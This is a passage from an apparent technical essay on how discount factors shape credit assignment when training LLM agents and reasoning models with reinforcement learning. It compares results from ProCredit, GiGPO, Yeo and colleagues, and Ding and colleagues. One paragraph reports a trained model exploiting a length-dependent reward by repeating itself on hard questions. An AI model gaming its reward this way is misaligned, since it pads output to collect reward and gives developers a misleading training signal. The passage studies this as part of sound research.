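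|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9B | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35B | 65.1% | 78.7% |

The paper attributes the loss to what it calls a length tax. Adding a turn that earns nothing delays all later rewards by one turn, which reduces their discounted value at every earlier turn by a fraction 1 − γ, or 5% at γ = 0.95. The reduction is the same whether or not the extra turn is useful. For example, an agent that first reads the list of alarms passes no check by doing so, but it may need the information to change the right alarm.

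Training records support this account. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of cases. Recalculating the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1 lowered the figure to between 5% and 16%.

The paper also divided the test tasks into three levels of difficulty, based on how often a model trained with plain GRPO completed them. The last column of the table below is a rough estimate of the final reward's value discounted to the first turn, calculated as the success rate × 0.95^(average number of turns − 1). The arrows point from γ = 1 to γ = 0.95.

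| Model and tasks | Average turns | Success | Estimated value at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 18.4 → 15.5 | 93.3% → 92.6% | 0.38 → 0.44 |
| 4B, medium | 23.9 → 20.2 | 73.8% → 69.0% | 0.23 → 0.26 |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 → 29.3 | 20.2% → 17.9% | 0.038 → 0.042 |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 → 14.0 | 95.2% → 88.6% | 0.43 → 0.45 |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 → 18.0 | 78.7% → 64.8% | 0.27 → 0.27 |
| 9B, hard | 31.2 → 24.1 | 19.4% → 9.8% | 0.041 → 0.030 |

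The 4B model's results were consistent with a discount of 0.95. It succeeded less often, but its runs were shorter and their discounted value was higher. The same was true of the 9B model on easy tasks, though its success rate there fell by more than six points, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that easy tasks were almost unaffected. On hard tasks, the 9B model's success rate fell so much that the discounted value fell too. The estimate is crude because the average includes failed attempts, but it suggests that a preference for speed doesn't fully explain the result.

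Another experiment in the paper points to a possible reason. It applied γ = 0.95 only to groups in which every attempt succeeded, and γ = 1 to all others. When every attempt succeeds, discounting only breaks the tie in favour of shorter attempts. The 4B model did about as well as without discounting, at 71.7%, but the 9B model dropped from 78.2% to 73.6%, and the 35B model from 78.7% to 74.3%. The same network handles all tasks, so habits of brevity learned on tasks it could already do may have carried over to tasks that needed more turns. The Blackwell argument doesn't rule this out, because it compares finished policies and doesn't cover how training on one task changes behaviour on another.

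The two parts of the credit also conflict when γ is below 1, since one rewards the undiscounted total and the other a discounted return. That conflict might be specific to this method, but the paper's tests of GiGPO, an earlier method that compares turns starting from the same state, make the conflict less likely to be the whole explanation. With the same progress rewards, raising GiGPO's γ from the default of 0.95 to 1 increased task completion from 69.8% to 75.3% at 9B and from 57.0% to 74.4% at 35B, but made almost no difference at 4B.

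### What γ counts, and how often

A discount factor γ of 0.95 per turn is about the same as 0.9999 per token if each turn contains 500 tokens. The final reward's value at the first step then depends on the number of steps. A solution of 218 tokens retains 98% of its reward at 0.9999 per token, while a task of 31 turns retains 21% at 0.95 per turn.

AppWorld runs last up to 50 turns. Keeping the distortion from discounting below 5% over 50 turns requires a γ of about 0.999, according to the bound from *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*. *ProCredit* tested only 0.95 and 1, so its results show that 0.95 was too low for these tasks, but not whether 0.999 would have shortened runs safely. The mathematics experiments tested several values and discarded any that reduced training accuracy, which partly explains their good results.

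The tasks also differ in how much the agent can leave out. In the guessing game, any turn beyond those required for binary search is wasted. The mathematics models could evidently drop a fifth or more of their reasoning with little loss. An AppWorld agent has to use some turns to find out what the apps contain, and skipping them can make the task impossible.

The algorithms distribute the discount differently. In the mathematics experiments, a longer correct response receives a lower score, but all its tokens share that score equally. When each turn has its own return, the early turns of a long run get much less credit for the final success than the late ones, so the agent may learn the later steps of a task before the earlier ones.

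### A different discount for each reward

Applying a low γ to each token can make a reasoning model impatient. Yeo and colleagues saw this when they used PPO to train a Llama-3.1-8B model that had already learned to write long solutions. Their reward for the final answer depended on the solution's length as well as its correctness. Correct solutions earned more if they were shorter, while wrong ones were penalized less if they were longer, to encourage the model to think for longer when it was likely to fail.

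With enough training, the model exploited this rule by repeating itself on hard questions. Discounting couldn't have created the same incentive, because a discounted wrong answer earns 0 at any length. To stop the repetition, Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for each repeated token. They expected the penalty to work best if it affected only the tokens just before it, which calls for a low γ. But a low γ on the answer's reward would give the early reasoning hardly any credit.

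They therefore gave each kind of reward m its own discount factor γₘ. If rₘ,ₜ₊ₖ is the reward of kind m that arrives k tokens after token t, the credit for token t is

Σₖ Σₘ γₘᵏ rₘ,ₜ₊ₖ − V(sₜ)

where V(sₜ) is the baseline, the network's estimate of the value at that point. With γ = 0.99 for the repetition penalty, a token ten places before a repetition receives 90% of the penalty, and one 500 places before it receives less than 1%. If the final reward used the same γ, half of all the credit for a long correct solution would go to its last 69 tokens.

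In experiments by Yeo and colleagues, the repetition penalty worked better with a lower γ, while the reward for the answer and the penalty for exceeding the length limit worked better with a higher one. When they lowered γ for the answer, the model performed worse and switched between approaches more often, abandoning any that didn't soon lead to an answer. They suggest that the useful early steps of a solution received too little credit. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it follows from how the formula distributes credit.

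Pitis showed that adding objectives with different discount factors can make an agent's plans inconsistent over time. That result matters if the factors express what the designer wants. Here the developer uses them for credit assignment, so that the learning algorithm credits each reward to the tokens that probably caused it. The developer wants a correct solution without repetition and doesn't care whether a repeated phrase comes early or late, so the separate discounts don't express a preference for getting clean text sooner than correct answers.

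### Discounting to reflect the order of turns

*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) introduced a discount explicitly to account for the order of an agent's turns. The agent solves mathematics problems in up to three turns, writing and running code as it does so. The last turn gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and any turn with a formatting error gets −0.1. The credit for a turn is the discounted return from that turn onward, standardised over all turns in all attempts at the same problem.

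The effect of order shows up when a successful three-turn attempt contains one formatting error. The table gives the returns before standardisation.

| Turn with the error | Returns from turns 1, 2, 3 at γ = 1 | Returns from turns 1, 2, 3 at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.71, 0.90, 1.00 |
| Second | 0.90, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.72, 0.80, 1.00 |

At γ = 1, the total for the attempt is 0.9 in both orders. The credit for individual turns still depends on the order, because a turn gets no blame for errors that came before it. Discounting makes the total slightly higher when the error comes later, since penalties shrink with delay, and gives less credit to turns further from the answer. It doesn't teach the agent whether to test its code before using the result, for example. The agent can learn that only if the order changes the final answer or the formatting errors.

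Ding and colleagues tested four values of γ on two benchmarks, MATH 500 and AIME 2024. The average accuracy was 45.4% at γ = 0.5, 45.1% at 0.7, 46.9% at 0.9 and 46.2% at 1. They conclude that 0.9 is the best balance between immediate and distant rewards.

A second set of results in the same paper weakens this conclusion. The full method also gives partial rewards to attempts with wrong answers if their code resembles the code in correct attempts. The paper adds the parts of the method one at a time.

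| Version | MATH 500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each turn | 72.15% | 20.21% | 46.18% |
| With discounting added | 69.94% | 20.63% | 45.29% |
| With discounting and partial rewards added | 72.47% | 21.25% | 46.86% |

The first and last rows are identical to the γ = 1 and γ = 0.9 results, respectively, in the other comparison. If these are the same runs, that comparison changed both the discount factor and the use of partial rewards, and the partial rewards may account for the whole improvement. Discounting alone lowered the average by 0.9 points. Testing γ = 1 with partial rewards would separate the two effects. With at most three turns, the first turn still receives 81% of the final reward at γ = 0.9, so even this test might find only a small difference.
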